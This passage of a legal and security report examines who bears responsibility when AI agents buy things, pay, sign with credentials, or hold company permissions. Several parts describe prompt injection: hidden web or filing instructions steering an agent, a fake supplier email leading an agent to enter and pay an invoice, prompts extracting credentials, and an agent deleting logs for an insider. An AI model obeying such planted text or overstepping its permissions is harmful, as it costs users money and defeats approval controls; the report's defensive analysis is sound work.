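However, the company that runs the AI agent might be a legal agent. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, leaves open whether a payment tool can create that relationship. If it can, the company would owe its user duties including loyalty, care and disclosure. A company that took commission from a printer manufacturer would then have to tell the administrator and get her consent before its AI agent recommended that manufacturer's printers.

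### One printer, ordered ten times

Now suppose the administrator asks the agent in her browser to buy one printer under $150 for her home. It finds a model for $140 but orders ten by entering the wrong quantity, and the shop charges her card $1,400.

In any state that has adopted UETA, she almost certainly has a contract to buy ten printers, because she put the agent to work, the shop's website accepted the order, and the shop never saw her instruction.

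Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must tell the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. The administrator could have relied on this rule if she had typed "10" instead of "1" on a site with no confirmation page. But her own software made the error, and the official comments limit the rule to human error.

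Even if a court treated the agent's mistake as her own, she would probably lose, because most shops show an order summary before taking payment, which gives a person a chance to notice the wrong quantity. Her agent's chance to notice it would count against her, even though she never saw the page.

That leaves the general law of mistake, under which American courts sometimes let one mistaken party cancel a contract. The mistake must be important, and the party must not have taken the risk of it. The party must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Small businesses often buy ten printers, so the shop had little reason to suspect a mistake. It would have had more reason if the order had been for ten thousand printers delivered to a flat. The shop could also argue that the buyer took the risk by letting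 software buy things unsupervised.

Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law is an optional rule for countries that covers unexpected actions by an AI agent. Under this rule, the shop could not rely on the order if the administrator could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She might meet the first condition, but the second is difficult to meet if the order looks as though a person placed it.

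*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a decision of Singapore's highest court, shows how hard it is to apply the law of mistake to software. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs exchanged currencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court held that the contracts remained binding. Because the programs followed fixed rules, it examined what the programmer had known and intended when writing them. That approach is much less useful with an AI agent, whose developers probably never thought about the particular purchase. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind should count but left the question to judges.

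In practice, the administrator's best hope is the shop's returns policy. Consumers in Britain and the European Union also have a legal right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. A return solves the printer problem without anyone having to decide who made the mistake. The legal right would not help her with ten plane tickets, because it does not cover passenger transport.

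### What the developer owes, and the "AI did it" defence

If the shop keeps the money, the administrator might try to recover it from the company that made the agent. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, describes disputes between users and agent platforms as the main legal risk.

Her contract with the developer probably limits what she can recover. Negligence and product liability claims are also difficult, because American courts often refuse to award damages in them for purely financial loss. Attendees at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that consumers would bring many small claims, since a claim takes time and money and arbitration clauses often prevent customers from suing as a group. Her loss on the nine unwanted printers is at most $1,260, which would cover only a few hours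 of a lawyer's time.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, so it does not apply when an agent merely spends too much.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provision came from Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

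If the administrator sued in California, AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing that the agent chose ten by itself. The developer could still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, or blame someone else, such as a shop with a confusing quantity box. AB 316 does not give her a new claim, so she would still have to prove that the developer owed her a duty and breached it. The law also applies to people who use AI, so she could not blame her agent's autonomy if it harmed somebody else.

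In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the error. A tribunal in British Columbia said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, rejected the argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The case involved a company's own chatbot, so it helps people who deal with a business's AI more than people whose own agent makes a mistake.

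The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a similar position. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, reports that he warned companies in September not to use agents to shield themselves from blame, and that he said it was too early for new laws about agents.

### Getting the money back from an American bank

A refund from the bank does not cancel the contract, so the shop could still demand its money. But for most consumers, the payment matters more than the contract.

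If the administrator paid with a debit card, Regulation E limits what she can lose through unauthorised transfers. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limit at $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, and generally $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she fails to report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

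These limits protect her only if the transfer was unauthorised. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which she receives no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave the card, code or other means of access. Under the official commentary, if she gives access to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than she allowed, she is "fully liable" unless she had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers.

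It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person under Regulation E. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that this leaves a gap in consumer protection, while Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" against the user.

For an ordinary mistake, Goodwin's conclusion seems right whichever way a court reads the word. If the agent is the administrator's tool, she initiated the transfer herself and no other person was involved. If the developer initiated it, she had given the developer access. Either way, the transfer falls outside the definition, and the bank does not have to refund it.

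The answer is less clear if a criminal hides instructions on a web page and the agent sends him $500. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) state that a consumer who is tricked into giving out her account details has not "furnished" access to the account. Here, though, the consumer knowingly gave access to a legitimate agent, and the criminal deceived the agent. The bank would say that the payment came from software she had let in. She could reply that the criminal initiated the payment and that she never gave him access. Her reading seems better because the exclusion for furnished access covers only the person she trusted with it. Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

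Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. The cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear how that test applies to AI. A cardholder may also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. This makes it easier for her to back out of an agent's purchase, according to Goodwin's analysis, reprinted by Mondaq. The card networks' own rules go further than the law and include extra rights to reverse a charge.

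Regulation E protects only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the administrator had used the company's debit card to order the ten printers for the office, these limits would not have applied.

### What British and European banks must prove

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she had agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank must prove that the payment was authorised, and a record that someone used her card or login is not necessarily enough. She normally loses at most £35 from an unauthorised payment, or €50 under the equivalent European rules, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Unlike Regulation E, neither set of rules has an express exclusion for payments made by people to whom she gave access. But she must take reasonable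 steps to keep her security details safe, and a bank could argue that typing them into an agent's browser was grossly negligent.

The more useful protection comes before the payment. For many online purchases, the bank must check two separate proofs of identity and link the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee. The administrator might get a request on her phone to approve a payment for ten printers, which she could refuse. If she approved it without reading the amount, she would probably still have consented. Banks can skip this check for some payments, including small ones and payments to businesses the customer has marked as trusted, so an agent that reorders from the same shop might never trigger it.

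British and European customers can also claim a refund of a payment they authorised if the payee initiated it, the customer had not agreed to an exact amount, and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to claim. The rule seems well suited to purchases by an agent with a vague budget, but a bank could reply that the agent agreed to an exact amount at the checkout.

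### Payment mandates

A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November conference where bankers discussed this problem. Several technology and payment companies have designed ways to record what a shopper has authorised.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are statements that a user signs with a cryptographic key. If the administrator is present, the purchase works roughly like this:

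1. She tells the agent what she wants.
2. The agent finds a printer, and the shop signs a basket listing the items and the price.
3. She reviews the basket on her own device and signs it, creating a Cart Mandate.
4. The payment network and the bank receive a separate record, which tells them that an agent took part and whether she was present.

If she will be away, she signs an Intent Mandate in advance, setting conditions such as the type of product, the maximum price and a deadline. The agent may buy when it finds a product that meets those conditions.

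FBT Gibbons explains that the signatures tie the purchase to the limits she set and help stop an attacker from changing the agent's instructions before they reach the shop. A signed mandate for one printer under $150 would be strong evidence that she hadn't authorized an order for ten. But if the agent wrote the mandate and left out the quantity, her signature would support the shop's case, even if she had asked the agent for only one.

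Visa Intelligent Commerce replaces the card number with a token for a particular agent. The cardholder confirms her identity and sets limits, and Visa can check the agent's payment request against those limits. Under Visa's related Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests to shops, much as OpenAI's cloud browser does.

OpenAI and Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside a chatbot. The user confirms the order in the chat, and Stripe issues a token that works with only one seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The seller receives the token instead of the card details and can accept or reject the order.

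| Scheme | What it can help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Google's Agent Payments Protocol** | That the user's key signed these limits or this basket, and that nobody changed them afterwards | Whether she read them, and whether they match her original request |
| **Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol** | Which approved agent made the request, and what limits Visa had on record | Whether a purchase within those limits was one she wanted |
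| **OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol** | That the payment went to the intended seller within the token's amount and time limit | Whether she noticed the quantity, and what she had told the chatbot earlier |

Suppose the administrator signs an Intent Mandate for a printer under $150 and goes to bed. The shop's site is slow to respond, so the agent assumes its order has failed and tries again nine times. Each order is for one printer at $140, so each meets the price limit. To stop the second order, the system would have to record that the first had used up the mandate.

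In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem, in which two simultaneous payments both pass a spending check because both are checked against the same balance. They propose reserving the money before approving a payment and issuing a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. Their company, ChainIT, sells this kind of system.

Mandates could also give the administrator a better claim under UETA. If two parties agree to use a security procedure that detects errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. A shop that agreed to check orders against signed mandates, but shipped ten printers on a mandate for one, might have to take nine back. This part of section 10 can apply even though the administrator's agent made the mistake because, unlike the rule for individuals,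 it covers errors by machines.

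## When does using a login count as a person's signature or approval?

When someone orders from an online shop, her login only helps to show who placed the order, and contract law determines the order's legal effect. Other rules treat the use of a personal credential as the signature itself. An American lawyer signs a court paper by filing it through her account, and a doctor signs an opioid prescription by completing a two-step login. An AI agent with one of these credentials could produce something that looks exactly like its owner's signature. A federal court would probably accept the signature on a court paper if the lawyer had authorised that particular filing. Under the American rules on drug records and controlled drugs, only the credential's owner may sign, and the European Union requires its strongest type of signature to be under the signer's sole control.

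### Filing papers in a federal court

In 2001 the US Supreme Court still understood a "signed" court paper to mean one with a handwritten name (Richmond, 2025, *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). Courts then moved to electronic filing, and in 2018 Civil Rule 5(d)(3)(C) created a uniform national signature provision (Campbell, 2017, *Summary of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules*). Under that rule, a filing counts as a person's signature if it comes through her e-filing account, she authorised it, and her name is in the signature block.

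*File a Case*, a guide from PACER, the federal courts' online records service, says more simply that every court with electronic filing treats the use of a lawyer's login and password as a signature. It leaves out the requirement that the lawyer authorise the filing, which is the condition an agent is most likely to fail to meet. Under the rule itself, a motion the lawyer never authorised is not signed, even if it was filed through her account with her name at the bottom.

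A lawyer who signs a paper also vouches for its contents. Under Rule 11, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments are defensible and that the factual claims have, or will probably have, evidence behind them. The Supreme Court has said that the signer represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". Richmond explains that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a colleague, so presumably she cannot delegate it to software either.

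Suppose a lawyer's agent drafts a motion and fills in the court's form, and the lawyer reads the motion and submits it herself. The agent has only prepared the filing, and the signature rule does not depend on who typed it. If she reads the finished motion and tells the agent to submit it, the filing still comes through her account with her authorisation, so it seems to meet the rule too. But if she tells the agent on Monday to file whatever the case needs that week, it is doubtful that she has authorised the motion it writes on Thursday, and she has made no inquiry into what that motion says.

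Individual courts add their own rules about who may use the login. In the Northern District of California, *Local Rule 5-1* lets a lawyer authorise "another person" to file with it, but the lawyer remains fully responsible. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, *Local Rule 5-7* forbids knowingly letting anyone but the filer's "authorized agent" use it, and *RCFC Appendix E* sets a similar limit in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The southern Indiana bankruptcy court's *Electronic Signature and Signature Block* requires an authorised agent to be on the staff of the filer's own firm, which excludes even a lawyer from another firm working on the same case.

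An AI agent is neither a person nor a member of staff. If its use of the login counts as use by someone else, the Indiana bankruptcy court forbids it. A lawyer could argue that only she has used the login because the agent is her tool, like a browser that fills in a saved password. That argument fits the way American law treats software elsewhere, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that bars even co-counsel from using the login. The argument is weaker still if the agent runs on another company's servers and that company can use the password.

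Giving an agent a login can cause problems even if the agent never files anything. In *Preventing third-party services' access to restricted information in CM/ECF*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Illinois warns lawyers that sharing their PACER credentials with an outside service gives that service access to sealed documents in violation of court orders. The notice does not mention AI, but a lawyer who connects an agent to her account so it can collect documents for a draft may be doing what the court warns against.

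A federal court must strike an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly corrects the omission. For a false certification, a judge may order a fine, payment of the other side's legal fees or dismissal of the case, but does not have to impose any sanction. The Indiana bankruptcy court presumes that anything submitted through a login came from the account holder, so a lawyer there who said that her AI agent had acted alone would have to overcome that presumption.

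### Signing records in a drug factory

Before a drugmaker ships a batch of tablets, a quality manager reviews the production record and signs it. The Food and Drug Administration's conditions for signing electronically, known as Part 11, are in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). The signed record must show the manager's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The credential is therefore evidence of the manager's specific decision as well as her identity.

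In a drugmaker's system, a signature needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password, unless the system uses fingerprints or other biometrics. A manager who signs several records in one continuous session must give all the components the first time and, each time after that, at least one that only she can use. An agent in a shop's logged-in session can order a second refrigerator without further proof, but an agent in a drugmaker's open session could sign a second record only if someone had also given it the password.

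The rule does not allow that. Each signature must be unique to one individual, and only its "genuine" owner may use it. The system must also prevent anyone else from using a signature unless at least two people collaborate. Saving the manager's password in an agent's settings defeats this protection, because a colleague who can instruct the agent could then obtain her signature without her help.

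The rule's text supports the view that an agent may not sign for the manager, even if the manager authorised its signatures in advance. DNXT Solutions' *The Regulatory Reality of AI and Electronic Signatures* (2026), a post by a software vendor rather than a legal authority, also concludes that agents may not sign, because a signature must be attributable to a specific individual. A drugmaker might argue that advance authorisation is enough, since the rule defines an electronic signature as one "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual". But that definition only covers what can be a signature. Who may use one is set by a separate provision, which would also exclude a trusted human assistant. An agent may still compare the batch's test results with the permitted limits and put the record in the manager's queue.

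Part 11 names no penalty, so any punishment comes from other drug law. But the agency accepts an electronic signature as equal to a handwritten one only if it meets Part 11's requirements, so the batch may lack a valid approval. The company must also have written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their signatures, and her employer could discipline the manager for lending hers.

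### Prescribing controlled drugs

The Drug Enforcement Administration's rules for controlled drugs, in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), define the moment of signing more explicitly. The screen must show the patient, the drug, the dose and the quantity, along with a statement to the doctor that "you are legally signing the prescription(s)". While this information is displayed, the doctor signs by completing a login with two of three factors: something she knows, a biometric, and a device separate from the computer.

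The doctor must keep sole possession of the device, and she may not share her password or let another person use either to sign. The rules do let her human agent, such as a nurse, enter the prescription for her to review and sign, but she is responsible if it is wrong. An AI agent that fills in the form from her notes seems to be in much the same position as the nurse.

The statement on the screen allows only the practitioner named on the prescription to complete the login that signs it. This excludes software as well as other people. By itself, the ban on lending the device to "any other person" might not cover software.

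The rules also make it harder for a doctor to approve an agent's work in bulk. She can sign several prescriptions with one login only if they are for the same patient and she has marked each one as ready. If an agent prepared refills for forty patients, she would have to log in at least forty times, though she might still sign some without reading them.

A doctor who fails to secure her credential can lose her registration to prescribe these drugs. If she discovers that someone has stolen or compromised it and does not report this within one business day, she may be responsible for prescriptions written with it. The software must not transmit a prescription unless the doctor has signed it in the required way, and the prescription is invalid if any required function was disabled at the time. However, an agent with the password and a code from the device might pass the software's signature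 check. The pharmacy's system may then check only a data field indicating that the doctor signed.

### Sole control in the European Union

The European Union's eIDAS regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), defines a signatory as a natural person, so neither a company nor an AI agent can be one. Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus*, a marked-up text from November 2025, shows that a draft amendment leaves that definition unchanged.

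The regulation recognises several grades of signature. An "advanced" signature must identify the signer, be uniquely linked to her and reveal any later change to the document. The signer must also be able to use the signing data, typically a secret cryptographic key, under her sole control "with a high level of confidence". A "qualified" signature also requires a certified device and a certificate from an approved provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU.

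A signer can have sole control of a key that someone else keeps. The regulation's preamble lets her entrust the signing device to another party if safeguards leave her in control of its use, and it provides for companies to run remote signing services on this basis. An agent could upload a tenant's lease to such a service and request her signature. If the tenant reads the lease and confirms on her phone, she alone has controlled the key. If the agent knows her PIN and can read the confirmation codes in her messages, she shares that control with anyone who can steer the agent.

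A signature made that way could still pass every technical check, because the mathematics shows only that someone used the right key. The regulation sets no penalty for a signer who lends her PIN, and it leaves rules about the form of contracts and other legal acts to other law. A national court would have to decide whether the tenant had signed. A signature isn't denied legal effect just because it isn't qualified, so losing qualified status matters most where the law requires it.

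Companies can instead use an electronic seal, which belongs to an organisation and shows that a document came from it and has not changed. An agent could seal a thousand invoices overnight without implying that any individual had read them. A seal therefore suits automation better than a borrowed signature, but it is not evidence that anyone approved the invoices.

sproof's *The KYA Concept*, from a company that sells electronic signatures, proposes a division of labour for banking. The agent first shows the bank a digital power of attorney linking it to its user. The bank then sends a signature request to the user's identity wallet, an app on her phone, and she confirms the transaction there. The agent has a recognised role in this design but never holds the means of signing.

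### Accepted, valid, and allowed

Three questions are separate: whether a login works, whether the resulting act has legal force, and whether the person who lent the login broke a rule. Courts have had to distinguish them because lawyers lend their logins to other people.

In a 2014 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas described a motion filed through the login of a suspended lawyer named Septowski. Nobody had turned off the login when the lawyer lost the right to use it, so the court granted the motion and reinstated the case before anyone examined whether the filing was proper.

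In *Gresham v. Romani*, a federal magistrate judge found that a New York lawyer who was entitled to file in the case had kept submitting letters and motions through a colleague's login, and had last used his own in May 2016. The court's system accepted the papers. If they had his name at the bottom, it is hard to say who signed them, because Rule 5 calls for an account and a name that belong to the same person.

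Judges have treated deliberate misuse much more harshly. *Judge bans lawyer from bankruptcy court* (Vieth, 2015) describes a suspended Virginia lawyer who used another lawyer's login to file new bankruptcy petitions. The judge called this forging the other lawyer's "official electronic signature" and barred the suspended lawyer from all bankruptcy work.

A person who lends their credentials can also be at fault. A discipline summary from Maryland Courts describes a lawyer who let employees of an Indian firm file trademark applications that bore his credentials, making it look as though he had properly reviewed them. He had also sponsored accounts at the trademark office for people not allowed to have them. The trademarks may still be valid despite his misconduct. In *Nallapati v. Justh Holdings* (2023), a federal court in North Carolina held that breaking the trademark office's signature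 rule did not invalidate an application.

In the case most like an agent's mistake, a law firm used its own lawyer's login. FindLaw's *Order Sanctioning Attorney* reproduces a 2024 decision about a married couple in South Carolina who had finished paying off their bankruptcy plan. At 9:17 one morning, someone on their lawyer's staff texted the wife that the firm would file a form that day and that she would probably get her discharge by July. She replied, "Ok thank you so much." By 10:48, the firm had filed the form through the lawyer's login, with both spouses' electronic signatures.

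The form stated under penalty of perjury that the couple had received no recent discharge, but they had received one in 2019. The record did not show that either spouse had read the whole form, or that anyone had contacted the husband before the firm filed it. The login correctly identified the lawyer. By filing the form, he certified that he had his clients' documented permission, which he did not have. There was also no evidence that he had personally overseen the form. The judge quoted an earlier warning that lawyers who delegate signing to staff "do so at their peril", and ordered the lawyer to pay the couple $500.

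An AI agent could easily have sent that text, taken the reply as consent and filed the form. The couple's signatures would have been just as defective, and the lawyer would have had no better excuse.

### Guidance on agents in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published court ruling or official guidance on an AI agent using a credential that counts as a signature under any of these four sets of rules. Courts have addressed AI mainly in relation to how lawyers write their filings. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes a growing number of judges' orders on generative AI, which raise questions of accuracy, disclosure and professional responsibility. A typical one, Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps lawyers and people representing themselves fully responsible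 for their filings, whatever tools they used. The order would make it hard for a lawyer to blame her agent for a filing, but it does not address whether she may give the agent her login.

Courts can also take a login away. In August 2026, a Connecticut judge withdrew electronic filing access from a plaintiff who was suing without a lawyer, according to Mealey's *Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections* (2026). The judge had found hidden instructions to AI systems in the plaintiff's papers, at least one of them meant to influence how an AI reviewing the case would rule. The dispute was about the content of the filings, but similar instructions could also cause a lawyer's agent to file something if it read the other side's papers while holding her login.

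### Two people or two accounts

Companies create their own formal approvals. Under two-person approval, two people must agree to the same action, such as a large bank transfer. Separation of duties divides a task into steps and gives them to different people, so nobody can complete it alone. In the refrigerator buyer's office, for example, the administrator might enter suppliers and invoices while the finance manager releases the payments, so a fake invoice would have to get past both of them.

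The controlled-drug rules use both methods to decide which doctors may sign. In a hospital, two people approve the list of doctors, which then goes to a separate department. One person there enters the permissions and another logs in to activate them. In a doctor's own practice, the second person must be a registered prescriber who confirms the change with her own two-factor credential. A receptionist, or an agent using her login, could therefore enter a new name but not authorize that person to sign.

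The same protection works in the office if the accounting system requires a second account to release payments. Suppose the administrator's agent reads a convincing email from a fake supplier and enters the invoice under her login. The payment still waits for the finance manager, whose job the agent hasn't taken over, to release it from his own account. That gives him a chance to notice that nobody has heard of the supplier.

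Now suppose the manager is on holiday and IT has temporarily given the administrator his approval role. Out of habit, she still asks a colleague to check the invoices she enters before she pays them. On a busy day, she tells her agent to clear the backlog. The agent adds the fake supplier, enters the invoice, approves it and pays it, all under her login. The system had allowed this since IT gave her the second role, and only her habit had kept entry and approval separate. In an incident at Amazon Web Services, described later, an agent also worked with an engineer's permissions and without a second person's approval.

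Requiring two accounts does not help if one agent can use both. To ask about cash flow, the manager might connect his account to the agent that already uses the administrator's. If the agent then enters an invoice under her login and approves it under his, the log looks as though two people followed the rules. An auditor would be more likely to miss this than a payment entered and approved under one login.

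Giving the second step to a different agent with its own account only partly solves the problem, because that agent may be fooled in the same way if it runs on the same model and reads the same email. A company that wants a second person's judgment must ask for something an agent cannot supply from a saved session, such as a fingerprint or a press on a separate device. It must also show that person the supplier and the amount, as the prescription screen shows the doctor the drug and the dose.

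## How do companies give agents identities and permissions?

A company that does this well gives each agent its own identity, limits it to the systems its job requires, and makes a named employee answerable for it. Many companies skip the separate identity. When Baron (2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, 43% said that agents at their organisations used shared service accounts, and 31% said that agents worked under an employee's identity. Unlike a borrowed login, the full procedure leaves a record of who at the company decided what the agent may do.

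### Request, sponsor and registration

The finance manager at the refrigerator buyer's office asks IT for an agent that matches invoices with deliveries every night. The manager writes down what the agent should do, which records it needs and what a mistake would cost.

IT first decides whether to build an agent at all. In Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May. The agencies also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped. An agent that marks invoices as matched or doubtful probably meets the low-risk standard because a person still decides what to pay, but an agent that pays them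 would not.

The finance manager becomes the agent's sponsor. She has to say what the agent is for and whether the company still needs it, but she does not need to know how it works because an engineer in IT looks after that. A department makes a poor sponsor because everyone in it can assume someone else is watching the agent. Anthony (2026), in *Identity security for AI agents*, reports that companies at a conference held by the identity vendor SailPoint were moving to named human owners.

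IT then adds the agent to a registry. An invented entry might look like this:

```
Name         invoice-matcher
Sponsor      Finance manager
Operator     IT applications team
Purpose      Match supplier invoices with delivery records
Runs         Weeknights at 1 a.m.
May          Read invoices and deliveries;
             mark an invoice "matched" or "query"
May not      Pay invoices; change supplier details
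Version      Model and instructions approved 2 Nov 2026
Next review  1 Feb 2027
Ends         30 June 2027 unless renewed
```

This entry is the employer's formal and fairly precise approval of a kind of work, but nobody has yet looked at the specific invoice the agent will later mark as matched.

A registry does little unless the company's systems enforce it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing access to any unlisted agent or key and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison can reveal agents that nobody registered and entries for agents that stopped working months ago but still have accounts.

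### Proving which program is running

The agent now needs a way to prove to the accounting system that it is invoice-matcher. IT could give it a password, but the password has to be stored where the agent can read it, and anyone else who reads it can impersonate the agent. Putting the password in a locked store doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then needs another password to open the store.

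Workload identity avoids this by having the company's infrastructure vouch for the program. A workload is a piece of software as it runs on a particular machine. Under SPIFFE, the standard for such identities described earlier, the process goes roughly like this:

1. IT writes a rule that software with certain properties is invoice-matcher. It might have to run on the finance servers, under a particular system account, from a build that IT has approved.
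2. When the agent starts, it asks a helper program on the same machine for its identity. It has no password to offer.
3. The helper asks the operating system what is making the request and compares the answer with IT's rule. The helper has already proved to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with evidence from the cloud provider.
4. The central server signs a certificate that ties the agent's name to a cryptographic key. The certificate might last an hour, and the helper replaces it before it expires.
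5. The agent shows the certificate to the accounting system and proves that it holds the matching key. The accounting system can prove its own identity in the same way.

The certificate identifies an AI agent's software, which is only part of what determines its behavior. If the agent's instructions are outside the approved build, someone could edit them so that the agent ignores differences under $500, and the certificate would stay the same. The cyber agencies recommend cryptographic checks on an agent's task definitions as well as its code, so that a changed instruction fails the check until someone approves it. These checks don't cover what the agent reads while it works, such as a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice.

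Companies also have to decide what counts as one agent. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may run for a few minutes, act for several people within one task, and pass work to subagents with permissions derived from its own. If forty copies of an invoice-matching agent share a name, the log can't show which copy went wrong, but registering each copy separately fills the registry with agents that ran for only a few minutes. A sensible compromise is to keep one lasting entry for the approved agent and give each run a temporary identifier.

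### Keys the agent cannot do without

Some services don't accept certificates. The courier that delivers the company's supplies, for example, may offer only an API key for looking up deliveries. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A company can keep the courier's key in a secret store, a guarded database that releases keys to approved software. Invoice-matcher presents its certificate to the store, which checks that the agent is allowed to have the key, releases it, and records the release.

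The company should also replace the key regularly, which engineers call rotation. IT creates a second key at the courier, puts it in the store, checks that the next night's run works, and deletes the first. This is easy if one agent uses the key, but companies often don't replace a shared key because they fear breaking a program that nobody remembers. Some stores can create a temporary database login for each run, so IT has no old login to delete.

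Prompt injection may make an AI agent reveal whatever it can read, a risk that older software did not have. In Baron's survey, 81% of respondents agreed that someone could manipulate an agent's prompt to make it disclose credentials. A gateway like the one suggested earlier for older systems reduces this risk because the agent never holds the courier's key, but an attacker could still get the agent to make a foolish request through the gateway.

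### Permissions, logs and removal

Least privilege means giving an actor only the permissions its task needs, and for invoice-matcher these are easy to list. IT might start it with read-only access. For a month it produces a report, which the administrator compares with her own matching. IT lets it mark invoices in the accounting system only after that. The cyber agencies recommend starting gradually like this, and making sure the company can reduce access if the results get worse.

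The list of permissions is much harder to write for a general assistant. An agent that an employee can ask for anything might need the calendar in the morning and the contracts folder in the afternoon, and a company that tries to anticipate every need will usually grant too much access. Anthony reports some movement towards just-in-time access, where an agent gets a permission when it needs it and loses it soon afterwards. A later section discusses whether permissions can follow each task.

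Systems should check permissions at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that includes a third-party scheduling tool. The organisation gives the tool broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on that decision. An attacker who takes over the tool can then reach customers' account settings, because the tool's permissions are never checked again. The agencies would also bar agents from changing their own permissions, and would have the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval. An agent that misjudges an action may well also misjudge whether that action needs approval.

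For each action, the company's log should show the agent's name, the person or schedule that started it, the version of its instructions, what it read and what it changed. Complete records are large and repetitive, and the agencies acknowledge that finding anything useful in them is hard. They are still necessary because an agent given the same instruction again may act differently. The agent should not be able to write to its own logs, and a person should review any request to delete log entries before it is carried out.

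In February, IT sends the finance manager a list of what invoice-matcher is allowed to do and what it has done. If it has never used its access to last year's deliveries, IT removes that access. A new model, a new tool or a change in the instructions should also prompt a review, since any of these can change the agent's behaviour without changing its permissions. During a review, the manager can also tell IT if nobody reads the agent's reports.

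Companies remove employees' access more reliably than agents' because the personnel department tells IT when an employee leaves, but no department does the same when an agent's project ends. Giving the agent's identity an expiry date makes removal the default. To remove an agent, IT disables its identity, cancels any tokens, deletes its courier key in the courier's system, stops the nightly schedule and keeps the logs. Deleting only the agent's program would leave a working key behind. If the finance manager sponsoring the agent leaves first, the agent needs a new sponsor, and a careful company suspends it until someone agrees to take over.

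### Its own identity or an employee's authority?

Invoice-matcher has its own identity because it does the same job every night, whoever is at work. If it ran on the administrator's authority, it would stop when she left the company, unless IT kept her account open to keep the agent running.

An agent with its own identity may do something for a person who has no right to do it, as with the salary request described earlier. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In the cyber agencies' example, an agent that installs security updates can write to almost any file on the company's computers. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

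When an employee asks an agent to do something, it is better for the agent to act on her behalf. Suppose 200 people use an assistant that answers questions from company files. If the assistant uses a delegated token that names both the user and the assistant, the file system can apply the permissions of whoever is asking. An administrator with access to the cleaning contract gets an answer about it, while a colleague without access is refused.

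The drawback is that an employee's permissions may go far beyond what her request requires. The human resources director can read every salary, so an assistant acting with all her authority could read them while arranging a lunch. The company can fix this by letting the assistant act only where both the director's permissions and its own registry entry allow it. It could then book the lunch but not open the salary file, even though the director can.

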